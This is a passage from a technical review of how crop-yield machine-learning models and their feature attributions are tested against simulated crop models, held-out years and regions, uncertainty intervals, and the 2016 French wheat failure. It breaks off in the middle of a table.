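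Early radiation correlated only weakly with the yield anomalies, so the team infer that it must help in combination with other features. It may do so by indicating which region a record comes from, since sunlight three months before sowing depends largely on latitude and the time of year, though they did not test this. Knowing the region could improve predictions because the target was relative to what is normal locally, so 80 mm of rain in a month could go with a good harvest in a dry region and a poor one in a wet region.

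That would also explain why holding out years made so little difference to the importance rankings. Every place is still in the training data, so a feature that identifies places still helps. The rankings from year folds and random folds had a Spearman correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.71 between climate folds and random folds. Sweet and colleagues offer another reason, that the climate changes little from year to year, so data from a new year rarely fall outside the range the forest was trained on. Either way, researchers who hold out years may get a more realistic R² but almost the same misleading explanation.

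The random-fold scores held up in the shuffling experiment, so the team think these scores may describe the forest accurately. The forest may really use early sunlight, although sunlight at that time has little to do with how LPJmL simulates maize growth. The team conclude that random folds may be best for finding faults in a model, and climate folds for studying what drives yield. An insurer checking its own model would want to see the high score for early sunlight, because it reveals a possible shortcut.

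Random folds also gave the steadiest scores from one fold to the next. This is to be expected because they all contain a similar mix of records, though researchers often interpret it as low uncertainty. In the climate folds, the importance of warm days rose steadily with the average number of warm days in a fold, up to about 40, and then varied. A single average across folds would hide that heat matters more in warm places.

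The choice of folds also affected forecasts. When the team used cross-validation to select up to 20 features and tune the forests, climate folds and year folds each led to a median R² of 0.42 for new regions and years, compared with 0.37 for random folds. Location folds did much worse, possibly because of the 20-feature limit. The study covered only random forests and permutation importance, so Shapley values might respond differently.

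### Searching for drivers that last

In their follow-up study with decoy variables, Sweet and colleagues searched for drivers directly instead of explaining a finished model. The final version, published in July 2026, has a harder test than the 2025 preprint and some different results. It uses US rainfed maize yields simulated by LPJmL and pDSSAT, and counts a harvest as a failure if it falls below the tenth percentile of yields in that place's training years. The training data end in 1937 and cover only places north of 35° latitude. The team tested the results on later years, up to 2016, and on places further south.

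The search has four steps:

1. Pick 30 random periods of at least two weeks and summarise ten daily weather variables over each, for example as a mean or as the number of unusually high days. Repeat this to make 100 pools of candidate features.
2. Select ten features from each pool, one at a time, by how well they help a tree-based model to predict failures in held-out blocks of three or four years.
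3. Group the 1,000 selected features by variable, type of summary and timing, and turn the ten largest groups into ten drivers.
4. Fit a logistic regression, a simple formula that converts a weighted sum of the drivers into a probability of failure.

One driver for pDSSAT was mean daily rain from day 23 to day 72 after planting. Each extra millimetre of rain per day multiplied the odds of failure by 0.65, which would lower a 10% risk to about 7%.

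The team measured accuracy partly by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen normal harvest. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table compares the ten drivers with the best of several conventional sets of up to 65 weather features.

| Test data | pDSSAT: ten drivers / best conventional set | LPJmL: ten drivers / best conventional set |
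|---|---|---|
| Later years, north of 35° | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.84 / 0.82 |
| Training years, south of 35° | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| Later years, south of 35° | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.83 / 0.84 |

The drivers predicted pDSSAT failures better than the conventional features did, especially in later years. For LPJmL, the two performed about equally well, although there were only ten drivers and the sets of conventional features were much larger.

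### A plausible driver that the crop model never reads

The team repeated the last part of the search 100 times with random selections of the pools to see how reliably it avoided decoys. No decoy appeared in any repeat for pDSSAT. For LPJmL, the decoys air pressure and specific humidity (the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air) appeared in three repeats each.

The result changed when the team removed the trend from the yields before defining failures. LPJmL's drivers then included no decoys, but specific humidity appeared among pDSSAT's drivers in 97 of 100 repeats, even though pDSSAT does not take it as input. The abstract says that the drivers consistently use only the variables each model takes as input, which is wrong for detrended pDSSAT yields.

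Humid air is often warm and tends to come with rain, so specific humidity may have summarised several real inputs in one number. Sweet and colleagues also point out in their revised manuscript that a crop model can internally estimate a quantity it does not take as input. Both models calculate how strongly the air draws water from the crop using available energy and a fixed coefficient, without humidity data. Humidity could therefore be a useful predictor of these yields, but changing it alone would not alter them.

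Most agronomists would accept humidity as a driver of maize failure, because dry air harms real maize. In a study of reported yields, humidity would count as a match with crop science. Here a crop model simulated the yields, and humidity is not one of its inputs, so it cannot have caused the simulated failures.

A driver can also be misleading even when it uses a permitted variable. In the preprint by Sweet and colleagues, each extra degree of mean daily minimum temperature from day 57 to day 125 multiplied the odds of failure in LPJmL by 0.94. In the published version, the figure for days 59 to 121 is 1.14, so warmer nights appear to raise the risk instead of lowering it. The crop model was the same, but the training data no longer included the south, and the other drivers in the formula were different. Even a simple formula can divide an effect among correlated drivers in different ways.

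Wind was also among LPJmL's drivers in the preprint, which linked it to nitrogen loss early in the season, but it is not among the ten drivers in the published version. LPJmL takes wind speed as an input, so this explanation may be correct, but its plausibility did not keep the finding from changing between versions.

Selecting features with year folds gave the highest share of variables that the crop models use, and random folds gave the lowest. Climate folds, which had produced the most plausible ranking in 2023, did worse than year folds this time. It is hard to say why, because the two studies differ in region, target and method, but neither climate folds nor year folds are a safe default. Accuracy differed little between designs compared with the drastic differences in the variables selected, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have had little warning that the drivers were wrong.

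### From simulated to reported maize yields

For reported US county yields, the team trained on 1983–2007 and tested on 2008–2017. Their four-driver model reached an AUC of 0.85. The share of counties it predicted would have failed harvests each year correlated with the reported share at 0.98, but with only ten test years, the 2012 drought could account for much of that. The model missed the 1993 floods even though they were in its training data, which supports the team's suspicion that it lacked a necessary input.

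They have since added soil moisture. *Using process-based model simulations to develop and validate a data-driven approach* (Sweet, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, reports sets of five drivers that reproduce both 1993 and 2012. In rainfed maize, failure was linked to long periods of wet soil after the crop was established and to more than 40 days of very dry air between flowering and maturity. Both links fit crop science. But the team already knew that the earlier model had missed 1993, so a flood they had not yet examined would be a better test.

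For irrigated maize, the drivers included the dewpoint near harvest, which is another measure of moisture in the air. An agronomist might suggest that humid air slows the drying of the grain. The dewpoint could also be a stand-in for another variable, as humidity was in the pDSSAT simulations. Reported yields have no list of inputs that would show which explanation is right.

### Thirteen crop models, several answer keys

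The right answer also depends on the crop model. In *Explaining climatic drivers of yield anomalies in global crop models*, Oberleitner, Baklanov and colleagues compared 13 process-based models run on the same weather for 1971–2015. They counted a maize yield as a failure if it was at least 15% below its trend. The share of failures ranged from 3% to almost 50%, depending on the crop model and climate zone.

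For each crop model and climate zone, the team trained XGBoost to predict failures from soil properties and four weather features: total rain, total solar radiation, and average maximum and minimum temperatures over the growing season. They then used SHAP to see which features raised the predicted risk. The table shows the main results for rainfed maize.

| Feature | Usual link with failure | Where the crop models differ |
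|---|---|---|
| Rain | Too little | In CYGMA, too much rain causes failures in the tropics |
| Solar radiation | No common direction | About half link failure to high radiation, the rest to low radiation or neither |
| Maximum temperature | Too high | In LPJ-GUESS, low temperatures matter more in tropical, arid and temperate zones |

The split over radiation has a physical cause. Too little sunlight reduces growth by limiting photosynthesis, but a lot of it can worsen a drought by increasing the crop's demand for water. When the crop models simulated fully irrigated maize, failures were mostly linked to low radiation. A benchmark that assumes radiation's effect has the same sign everywhere would therefore reject some faithful explanations of these crop models.

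Low rain in arid regions is a safer expectation because the 13 models agreed most clearly on it. Agreement makes an expectation less dependent on one team's equations, but the models could still contain the same error.

These results come from XGBoost models trained to imitate each crop model, not from the crop models' equations. Oberleitner and colleagues tuned XGBoost on folds with the same proportion of failures but did not hold out whole regions or years, so some scores could reflect features that identify places. Total radiation also depends on how long the crop grows, so a high total can mean bright days or just a long season, and the date of maturity differed greatly between crop models.

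Changing one input and rerunning the crop model would be more direct than using SHAP. An earlier project did this for temperature, rain, carbon dioxide and nitrogen, but needed more than 700 global simulations per crop. Oberleitner and colleagues chose SHAP partly because it works on existing simulations. A few reruns could still check the most surprising SHAP results, such as heavy rain causing failures in CYGMA.

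### What simulated harvests leave out

Maize simulations leave out pests and diseases, and hardly include farmers' responses to the weather. In the US simulations, planting dates differed between places but not between years, whereas real farmers may wait for wet soil to dry before planting. The 2023 LPJmL simulations also left out fertiliser. A yield model trained on reported harvests can wrongly attribute the effects of any of these factors to weather, and simulations without them cannot test for that error.

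Oberleitner and colleagues found a possible example when they repeated their analysis on a global dataset of reported yields. In the tropics, rain was hardly linked to failures, although it was the leading driver in the simulations. They warn that pests, diseases and changes in farming may explain the difference.

Process-based models also tend to underestimate damage from extreme weather. Sweet and colleagues cite evidence of this for heat and drought, and Oberleitner and colleagues for extreme rain in the United States. If these simulations supply the right answers for the test, the effects could therefore have the right sign but be too small. A yield model that correctly predicts a 7% loss for a full day at 40 °C might then score poorly. Field trials and reported yields are better evidence of an effect's size.

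The task is also easier because the weather features came from the same records that drove the crop models, with no measurement error. A method that wrongly identifies humidity as a driver under these conditions could easily do so with real records. Even a method that avoids this mistake may still fail when the inputs are noisy or an important one is missing.

None of these studies used satellite images, so they did not test whether an explanation can separate drivers from symptoms. Simulations could be extended to test this. Many process-based models calculate daily leaf area, which an analyst could convert into an approximate NDVI series, adding noise and removing cloudy dates. The analyst could impose a July drought in the simulations, train a yield model on the weather and the simulated NDVI, and see how much of the yield loss SHAP attributes to the missing rain and how much to the browning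 canopy.

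## Testing the model on years and regions it has not seen

The most direct way to expose spurious correlations in real harvest data is to train the model without some years or regions and then test it on them.

### What each split shows

Which data to hold out depends on how people will use the model. An insurer may want to predict next season's yield in districts with long yield records, while a relief agency may want to predict this season's yield in a country with almost no yield records.

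| Held out | What the model still sees in training | Use that the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Random fields | Fields from the same farms and seasons | Filling gaps in a map of a past season |
| Whole years | The same places in other years | Forecasting a new season in familiar places |
| All years after a certain date | The same places in earlier years | The same, without help from later harvests |
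| Whole regions | Other regions in the same years | Mapping a region that has no yield records |
| Regions and years together | Neither the place nor the season | Forecasting a new season in a new region |
| Extreme seasons | Ordinary seasons | Warning of a crop failure |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Harvesting AlphaEarth* compares county yield models trained on AlphaEarth's 64 numbers per pixel with those trained on conventional satellite and weather features. The table gives R² for random forests trained on US data from 2017 to 2024.

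| Test | Corn: AlphaEarth / conventional | Soybean: AlphaEarth / conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out years | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.74 / 0.71 |
| Trained in the west, tested in the east | 0.51 / 0.60 | 0.39 / 0.59 |
| Trained in the east, tested in the west | 0.02 / 0.66 | −0.28 / 0.53 |

Testing only on new years would have favored AlphaEarth, a reasonable choice for forecasting in the same counties but a very poor one for a new region. Changing the scale can also make predictions much worse. When the team trained random forests on county averages of winter wheat and applied them to single fields, R² was −0.18 with AlphaEarth and 0.20 with conventional features.

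Extreme seasons should be tested separately because ordinary seasons dominate an average score. *In-season performance of European Union wheat forecasts during extreme impacts* (van der Velde, Baruth and colleagues, 2018) examines the JRC's wheat forecasts for 25 countries between 1993 and 2013, using the years with the lowest, median and highest yield in each country. By July, forecasts for the median years were within about 2% of the reported yield. Forecasts for the worst years were about 10% too high, and those for the best years about 8% too low. Analysts anticipated drought losses about two months ahead but had less warning of losses from late-season rain.

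Part of this pattern would appear even with perfect methods. Suppose 7 t/ha is the best possible forecast every year, and the harvest varies unpredictably around it. The lowest of 21 harvests will be below 7 t/ha, so its forecast will look like an overestimate. An analyst could avoid this problem by choosing the test seasons by their weather rather than by their harvests, for example by holding out the wettest tenth of springs.

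### Two held-out years of German wheat

In *Generalization and Feature Attribution in Machine Learning Models for Crop Yield* (December 2025), Roland Baatz asked whether models that fail in new years still produce believable explanations. Baatz used winter wheat yields from German districts and weather averaged over each district's wheat land. The weather features included weekly and monthly temperature and rain, drought indices, and counts of frost days, hot days and thunderstorms.

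Baatz trained random forests, XGBoost and two kinds of neural network on many sets of features. Some models predicted the yield itself, while others predicted one of three measures of how far the yield was from a reference level, such as the district's average over ten earlier years.

The validation set consisted of all records from 2004, a high-yield year, and 2018, a low-yield year. A random 10% of the other records from 2000 to 2022 formed the test set. So if the test set contained a district's yield for 2015, the training data included most other districts' yields for that year.

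Every model had a positive R² on the random test set, but some models of each of the four types had a negative R² on the held-out years, 2004 and 2018. Tree-based models with better scores on the random test set also tended to do better in the held-out years. Neural networks with better scores tended to do worse, so choosing a network by its score on the random test set would have been counterproductive.

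Few models beat a reference model that used only each district's mean yield. The reference model predicted the same yield for a district every year, so all of its skill came from separating high-yielding districts from low-yielding ones. Most of the weather features added little to that skill.

Baatz then computed SHAP scores for the tree-based models, including those that had failed. The failed models still produced interpretable feature rankings, and mostly the same features ranked as important in random forests and XGBoost. This overlap is weak support for the rankings, because both algorithms were trained on the same data and could have fit the same chance correlation.

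The study is a good reason to distrust explanations of models tested only on random records. It doesn't show how often agronomists would be fooled, because "credible" is the author's own description and nobody compared the rankings with a benchmark or asked a panel to judge them.

The evidence about new years is also limited. Testing on two seasons chosen for their unusual yields can show that a model fails, but not how often it would fail in ordinary seasons. The paper says that tuning minimised the error on "the validation set". If this means 2004 and 2018, those years were used to tune the models, which would perform worse on years they had not seen than the reported results suggest.

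### Do failing models rely on fewer features?

Baatz also claims that failing models give very high SHAP scores to a few features, while sound models spread importance across many. If so, forecasters could spot a bad model from its explanation alone. But the comparison doesn't establish this, because the failing models also tended to have fewer features.

Suppose two models, one with two features and one with 30, both predict a yield 0.6 t/ha above the baseline, and the difference is credited equally to each model's features. Each feature then scores 0.3 t/ha in the first model and 0.02 t/ha in the second, although neither model relies more on any one feature than on the others.

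The models also had different targets. A Shapley value has the same unit as the prediction, so a score in kilograms per hectare can't be compared directly with one in percentage points. The study does not describe any rescaling that would make them comparable.

A fairer test would give every model the same features and the same target, and measure concentration from shares of importance:

concentration = sum of squared shares

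For four features with equal shares of 25%, the squared shares sum to 0.25. For shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10%, they sum to 0.52. An analyst could hold out each year from 2000 to 2022 in turn and check whether models with more concentrated shares lose more accuracy. They may not, because a model could rely on a few real drivers. Sweet and colleagues predicted US maize failures well with only four.

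### Losses across regions and countries

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Climate-Aware Crop Yield Prediction with Earth Observation Data* (Chakravarty, 2025) measures how much accuracy two deep networks, GNN-RNN and MMST-ViT, lose in parts of the United States they were not trained on. GNN-RNN uses several years of weather and passes information between neighbouring counties. MMST-ViT is a transformer that combines weather with Sentinel-2 images.

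The study divided about 1,200 counties into seven farming regions and tested all forecasts on data from 2022. For each test region, it compared a network trained on that region's earlier years with one trained on three other regions. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error), converted from bushels per acre to t/ha.

| Crop and test region | GNN-RNN: trained in same region / elsewhere | MMST-ViT: trained in same region / elsewhere |
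|---|---|---|
| Corn, Eastern Uplands | 1.68 / 1.73 | 1.64 / 1.94 |
| Corn, Heartland | 1.42 / 1.74 | 2.09 / 2.19 |
| Corn, Northern Great Plains | 1.36 / 2.01 | 2.74 / 3.15 |
| Soybean, Eastern Uplands | 0.37 / 0.47 | 0.60 / 0.61 |
| Soybean, Heartland | 0.41 / 0.66 | 0.68 / 0.78 |
| Soybean, Northern Great Plains | 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.76 / 0.82 |

In new regions, GNN-RNN's error rose by 3 to 59% and MMST-ViT's by only 1 to 19%, but GNN-RNN was still more accurate in all six tests. MMST-ViT's accuracy fell less mainly because it was lower to begin with, so a small drop indicates a good model only if the error is also small.

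Chakravarty found the Prairie Gateway, on the southern plains, the hardest region to predict. GNN-RNN's soybean error there was 0.79 t/ha when it was trained on the region's own past data and 1.30 t/ha when it was trained on data from the Heartland. The study cites the dry climate and irrigation, which was not among the inputs, as reasons. A network that learned how rain affects yield on rainfed farms would be wrong about irrigated ones, even if its explanation matched the agronomy of the Heartland. All these figures come from one test year, 2022, so they may partly reflect that year's weather.

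Predicting yields in an unseen country was harder still. In the African maize study, Adjei tested three sets of inputs by training on four countries and predicting the fifth. One set consisted of 23 ordinary satellite and rainfall features. The other two were outputs of large pretrained networks, Prithvi (trained on satellite images) and ViT-Base (trained on everyday photographs). R² was between 0.17 and 0.30 with random folds, but between −0.09 and −0.03 with whole countries held out.

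Adjei mostly blames differences in average yield between countries, and the published figures support this. The training yields average about 3.0 t/ha without Nigeria, more than twice the Nigerian figure, and 2.5 t/ha without Rwanda, about 60% of the Rwandan figure. Predicting each country's own average would have given a typical error of about 1.56 t/ha, compared with at least 1.85 t/ha for the models. A few years of national statistics would therefore have predicted yields better than any of the pretrained networks.

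The Nigerian figures were averages for administrative areas rather than fields, but R² stayed negative when Adjei left Nigeria out. The test put Prithvi at a disadvantage because it is designed for a series of images and received only one composite per season. The test also does not show whether the models could at least rank the fields within a new country, which would be enough for some uses.

Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, tested a newer version of Prithvi that its developers had trained to map US crop types. They applied it without changes to 37 sites in 12 countries. On average, it classified 65% of pixels correctly in the United States, 55% in South America, 46% in Canada and 40% in Europe.

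Mismatched land classes contributed to this decline, along with distance. The model divides land into 13 classes, some of which do not fit other countries' maps well. When Kolluru and colleagues merged the three pairs that it confused most, average accuracy rose to about 67% in the United States, 66% in South America and 65% in Canada, but only 44% in Europe. Merging classes can't lower accuracy, and two of the merged classes were forest and wetland, so these figures are weak evidence about crops. But they show that mismatched definitions can look like a failure to transfer. Yield models face the same risk when countries measure yield at different moisture contents or count abandoned fields differently.

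The model's accuracy also depended on when the images were taken. It uses three images spread over the season. At eight sites, the team tested it on images from the local growing season and on images from outside it. In Urbana, Illinois, accuracy fell from 76% to 10% with the out-of-season images, although the place, year and reference map were the same. A yield model trained on crops that flower in July could fail in the same way where the crop flowers in May.

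### Confident and wrong

A user in a new region has no harvests to check the model against and may rely on the model's confidence instead, but that confidence can stay well above its accuracy. In Urbana, the average probability that the crop-type model gave its chosen class fell from 0.78 to 0.57, while accuracy fell to 0.10. In Kearney, Nebraska, the average probability fell from 0.85 to 0.76, while accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.36.

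Kolluru and colleagues recommend a different measure, Monte Carlo dropout. They ran the model 20 times, each time with random parts of its final layers switched off, and averaged the class probabilities. They then calculated the entropy of those averages, which is high when many classes are about equally likely. Entropy was higher for the out-of-season images at all eight sites.

Average confidence also fell at all eight sites, so entropy did no better than confidence if any change in the right direction counts as a warning. Entropy also has no usable alarm level. Its value for the out-of-season images of Kearney was 0.76, which was lower than its value for the correctly timed images at six of the eight sites. A user could recognise 0.76 as a warning only by comparing it with a correctly timed run in Kearney.

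The usual measure of confidence in a yield forecast is the spread of predictions across an ensemble, such as the trees of a random forest. A narrow spread, such as 100 trees predicting between 6.8 and 7.2 t/ha, does not show that the forecast is accurate, because the trees were all trained on the same harvests and share the chance correlations in them. In the earlier example of dark and pale soil, all the trees would predict the same wrong yield for the new region.

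Trees also can't extrapolate. If the wettest spring in the training data had 300 mm of rain, each tree treats a spring with 450 mm exactly like one with 300 mm. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) gives a simple example in which the uncertainty interval from a linear regression widens as the inputs move away from the training data, while the interval from a random forest keeps the same width.

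Conformal prediction makes intervals from errors on data that the model did not train on. The analyst sets aside n harvests, records the size of each error, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest:

interval = prediction ± q

q = the error at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1. With 99 harvests, q is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 t/ha, a forecast of 7 t/ha gets an interval from 6.2 to 7.8 t/ha. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that such an interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time, whatever the model, if the new harvest is exchangeable with the set-aside ones, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them.

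A new season doesn't meet that condition if the set-aside harvests come from the model's training years. Treating each whole season as one case would be sounder, but it requires many seasons. With one error from each of eight held-out seasons, the formula can't produce an interval, because it uses the ninth-smallest error and there are only eight. With nine seasons, the interval has to be as wide as the largest error.

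The guarantee also holds only on average. If one season in ten is a drought, intervals that contain 97% of yields in normal seasons and 30% in drought seasons reach 90% overall, even though they miss most yields in droughts, when the forecast matters most.

Outside agriculture, *SteelAgent* (2026) tested 90% intervals for predicted steel strength on data sources left out of training. In the worst case, the intervals contained only 37.6% of the true values. Their average width varied little, from 357 to 412 megapascals across tests, so it gave hardly any indication of the low coverage.

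Weighted conformal prediction is a partial remedy. It gives more weight to the set-aside cases that resemble the new ones, so the range around a forecast for a dry region would depend mainly on past errors in dry places. This restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the same inputs still lead to the same yields. It would not help with the pale soil, because there the same brightness goes with a different yield.

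### Measuring how unfamiliar a field is

Meyer and Pebesma propose checking whether a new place resembles the training data at all. They divide each feature by its standard deviation and multiply it by its importance in the model. Then they calculate a dissimilarity index:

dissimilarity index = distance to the nearest training point / average distance between training points

In their example, the nearest training point is 2.46 units away and the average distance is 2.29, so the index is 1.07. Places with an index below a threshold form the "area of applicability", where the model's cross-validation error should hold on average.

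The threshold comes from the training points. Each point gets an index based on its nearest neighbour in a different fold, and the 2020 preprint sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of these values. According to *waywiser* (2023), the final 2021 paper instead uses the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) explains in simple terms that a place is outside the area if it is more dissimilar than anything seen during cross-validation.

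The area therefore depends on how the analyst splits the data. With random folds, the nearest neighbour may be an adjacent field, which gives a low threshold and a small area. Holding out whole regions gives a larger area but a larger expected error. A map that combined the error from random folds with the area from regional folds would greatly understate the error.

Meyer and Pebesma tested the index on 972 simulated tasks, each predicting a made-up variable calculated from climate data across Europe. Errors inside the area closely matched the cross-validation error, and errors outside were considerably larger. But the same formula applied everywhere in Europe, so the simulations tested only unfamiliar inputs and not familiar inputs that have a different effect. The new region with pale soil would have an index close to zero, although the model's prediction there is wrong.

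Weighting variables by importance can also hide differences that affect yield. Suppose a model relies on spring rain (weight 1) and hardly uses December temperature (weight 0.1). A new season differs from the most similar past one by 0.5 standard deviations in rain and 3 in temperature. The weighted distance is √(0.5² + 0.3²), or about 0.6, while with equal weights it would be about 3.0. If December temperature has little effect on yield, the low figure is appropriate. If the model hardly uses it only because no past December was warm enough to matter, the index will miss the difference that makes the new season dangerous. An analyst can calculate the index with and without the weights and examine places where the results differ.

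### The French wheat harvest of 2016

France had its worst wheat failure in more than half a century in 2016. According to FranceAgriMer (2017), the national farm products agency, common wheat yields fell from 7.93 t/ha in 2015 to 5.37 t/ha. Ben-Ari, Boé and colleagues (2018), in *Causes and implications of the unforeseen 2016 extreme yield loss*, studied the 27 departments that grow most of the country's wheat. Yields there were 27.7% below trend on average, and all 27 departments had extreme losses.

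Forecasters noticed the bad weather but expected the crop to withstand it. *August 2016 WASDE Lockup Briefing* (USDA, 2016) reports that in May analysts discussed torrential rain in northern France and thought yields would be good if the rain eased in June. The JRC's June bulletin had the headline "Fairly good yield outlook for the EU-28", although it was less positive about western Europe (Baruth, van den Berg and Niemeyer, *JRC MARS Bulletin*, 2016). On 8 July, as harvesting began, the European Commission still expected an above-average soft wheat crop for the EU (Reuters, *EU slashes rapeseed outlook but says soft wheat will be above average*, 2016). By early August, the French farm ministry had cut its yield forecast from 7.07 to 5.57 t/ha within a month (Dow Jones, *Strategie Grains Cuts French Wheat Harvest Forecast*, 2016).

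Just before the harvest, public forecasts were still 7.23 t/ha, nearly 1.9 t/ha above the final figure. Past errors had been much smaller. Van der Velde and colleagues put the average error of the JRC's final forecasts for French soft wheat at 0.22 t/ha, which in percentage terms was the lowest error for wheat of any EU country. A 90% interval based on those errors would almost certainly have excluded the actual yield.

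In *The extreme 2016 wheat yield failure in France*, Nóia Júnior, Deswarte and colleagues (2023) used field trials at eight research stations between 2014 and 2019 to work out what had happened to the crop. In 2016, the wheat had up to 40% fewer grains than expected, and the grains were up to 30% lighter. A crop with both of these maximum reductions would yield 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of the normal amount. That is a 58% loss, close to the 55% loss in the worst districts. The team combined the trials with statistical and crop models to estimate how much each cause contributed to the loss.

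| Cause | When it acted | Share of the yield loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too little sunlight | Around flowering | 31% |
| Damage to the florets, which form the grains | Around flowering | 19% |
| Lack of oxygen in waterlogged soil | Grain filling | 26% |
| Fungal diseases of the leaves | Grain filling | 11% |
| Ear blight | Grain filling | 10% |

Half of the loss arose around flowering, as crop physiologists would expect for wheat, but satellite images would have shown little of this damage. Ben-Ari and colleagues think experts may even have felt reassured by high biomass at the end of winter and by their confidence in fungicides. According to Nóia Júnior and colleagues, most crop models account only for heat and lack of water.

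The neural networks of Paudel and colleagues also missed the failure. Their inputs for a mid-July harvest stopped in mid-May, so they could not have included the end of the wettest May since 1959 or any of the darkest June.

Ben-Ari and colleagues searched weather records for 1959 to 2016 for inputs that could have served as a warning, and selected four: rain in November, rain in spring, minimum temperature in June, and the number of December days with a maximum between 0 and 10 °C. The effects of cool December days and spring rain depended on each other. A fall from 20 to 10 cool December days raised the modelled probability of losing more than 10% of the yield from 0.12 to 0.20 with average spring rain, and from 0.20 to 0.51 in a wet spring.

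After the team refitted the formula without the 2016 harvest, it still put the probability of a loss above 15% that year at 0.71, about ten times the usual rate. But this was not a true forecast, because the team had chosen the four inputs with 2016 in the data, as they acknowledge. The exact probabilities are not reliable either. A separate formula put the probability of a loss above 10% at only 0.46, although it should be at least as high as the probability of a loss above 15%.

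The reason December mattered is also uncertain. Wheat needs cold weather before it can flower, but the crop had received enough cold by the end of winter. Ben-Ari and colleagues suggest that the mild weather let pests and fungi build up, but disease accounted for only about a fifth of the loss in the field trials. December 2015 was the warmest December in the records, so the December input may have been selected partly because it distinguished 2016 from other years.

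A better split would probably not have revealed the weakness before 2016. Only three earlier springs (1983, 2000 and 2012) had similar weather, and none brought a comparable loss, so a test on wet springs would have made the model look reliable. The closest match for autumn warmth and spring rain together was 2007, when the JRC's forecast for France was more than 10% too high, but an error in a single year is easy to dismiss.

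Held-out data can test a model only on the kinds of season in the records. To test it on other kinds, an analyst can change the inputs and compare the model's response with field trials. For a wheat model, the analyst could cut sunlight around flowering by 60%, as in the shading experiment. If the model still predicts a normal yield, it has not learned how sunlight at flowering affects yield, however well it scores on past years. A model with no sunlight input can't be tested this way, but the forecaster then knows before the season starts that it could miss the effect of a dark June.

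## Deciding what a mismatch means and what to change

Suppose a wheat model predicts held-out years well, but its attributions give a high score to January temperature, which should hardly matter according to the benchmark. This mismatch has four possible causes. The model may rely on a spurious correlation in its data, such as when a region with good soil also has mild Januaries. The explanation may be unfaithful, in which case the model hardly uses January temperature. The benchmark may be wrong or come from another region or crop type. Or the model may have found a real relationship that nobody has described.

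### Four checks, cheapest first

| Check | Cost | Result | Cause it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the model again with a different method | Hours | The mismatch disappears | Unfaithful explanation |
| Remove the feature, retrain, and test on held-out years and regions | Days | The error stays the same or falls | Accident of the data |
| Test the relationship within each region | Days to weeks | It disappears within every region | Accident of the data |
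| The same | The same | It holds in some regions, for example only where farmers don't irrigate | Benchmark that does not apply everywhere |
| Run a field trial or a causal analysis | Months to years | The effect appears when other conditions are equal | New finding, or a wrong benchmark if earlier trials had already shown the effect |

The first check should use a method that works differently from the original one. Integrated gradients would add little to GradientSHAP because the two are closely related. It would be better to raise January temperature step by step and watch how the prediction changes. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction to particular parts of particular training images, and report that this reveals shortcuts that conventional methods miss. A similar method could show that a yield model's forecast depends mainly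 on training fields from one farm.

An analyst can also test the explanation method itself. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) describes a test with a dummy feature that the model does not learn to use. At test time, the researchers replace the feature's values with numbers that correlate with the correct answer. An explanation that then gives the feature a high score probably describes the data instead of the model.

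Removing a feature is informative only if no other input can replace it. December and February temperatures carry some of the same information as January's, so the analyst should remove all three together. Swapping the feature's values between fields, as in the coordinate test, is quicker but shows only whether the model relies on the feature.

The quick checks can rule out causes more easily than they can establish a discovery. In the example below, the starting probabilities are guesses. A second method shows the same mismatch with probability 0.3 if the explanation is unfaithful and 0.9 otherwise. Removing the feature raises the held-out error with probability 0.8 if the relationship is real and 0.2 otherwise.

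| Cause | At the start | After a second method repeats the mismatch | After removal also raises the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident of the data | 50% | 58% | 28% |
| Unfaithful explanation | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Wrong benchmark | 20% | 23% | 45% |
| New finding | 10% | 12% | 23% |

Even after both checks, a mismatch is only half as likely to reflect a new finding as a wrong benchmark. A search of the agronomic literature could show which it is, and would cost much less than a field trial.

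### Warm, dry winters and sunflower yields

Science Societies' *Explainable AI helps describe how weather conditions impact sunflower yield* (2025) summarises a US study that found a mismatch of this kind. Majumder and Mason combined half a century of county sunflower yields with weather records. Their models linked summer heatwaves and drought to lower yields, as agronomists would expect. The models also linked warmer, drier winters to lower yields, although winter is outside the growing season.

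The preprint, *Sunflower yield modeling with XAI*, covers 1976 to 2022 and names maximum temperature and total rain in summer as the most critical variables. It leaves soil and farming practices to future research, so the models cannot show why winter matters. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Soil water.** Rain and melted snow from the winter stay in the soil, and the crop uses them in summer. A dry winter leaves less water, and a warm one may increase evaporation.
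- **Pests.** More insects and fungi survive a mild winter.
- **A regional stand-in.** According to the Ag Marketing Resource Center's *Sunflower Profile* (2022), production is largest in the Dakotas but extends to Colorado, Kansas and Texas. A model could use a warm, dry winter to recognise the southern plains, where yields may be lower for other reasons.

Here too, the quick checks come first. An analyst could raise the winter temperature fed to the trained model and see whether the forecast falls, then retrain the model without winter weather data and test it on whole held-out years instead of random counties.

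The next step is to subtract each county's average yield and winter weather from its yearly values. If the link disappears, winter was probably a stand-in for the region. The general rise in yields is unlikely to have caused the link between warm winters and low yields, because winters have also warmed, and two rising trends would make warm winters look good for sunflowers. But if farmers moved sunflowers onto poorer land within a county while winters warmed, the comparison would still be misleading.

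*Prediction of municipality-level winter wheat yield based on meteorological data* (Murakami, Shimoda and colleagues, 2021) shows why such tests should also look at regions separately. It covered 119 municipalities on the Japanese island of Hokkaido over 14 years. Rain, minimum temperature and sunlight during grain filling had significant effects across the island, but the effect of snow depth depended on the site, so a single average for snow would have described few of those places correctly.

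If the sunflower link survives within counties, more specific tests can separate soil water from pests.

| Test | Expected if soil water is the cause | Expected if pests are the cause |
|---|---|---|
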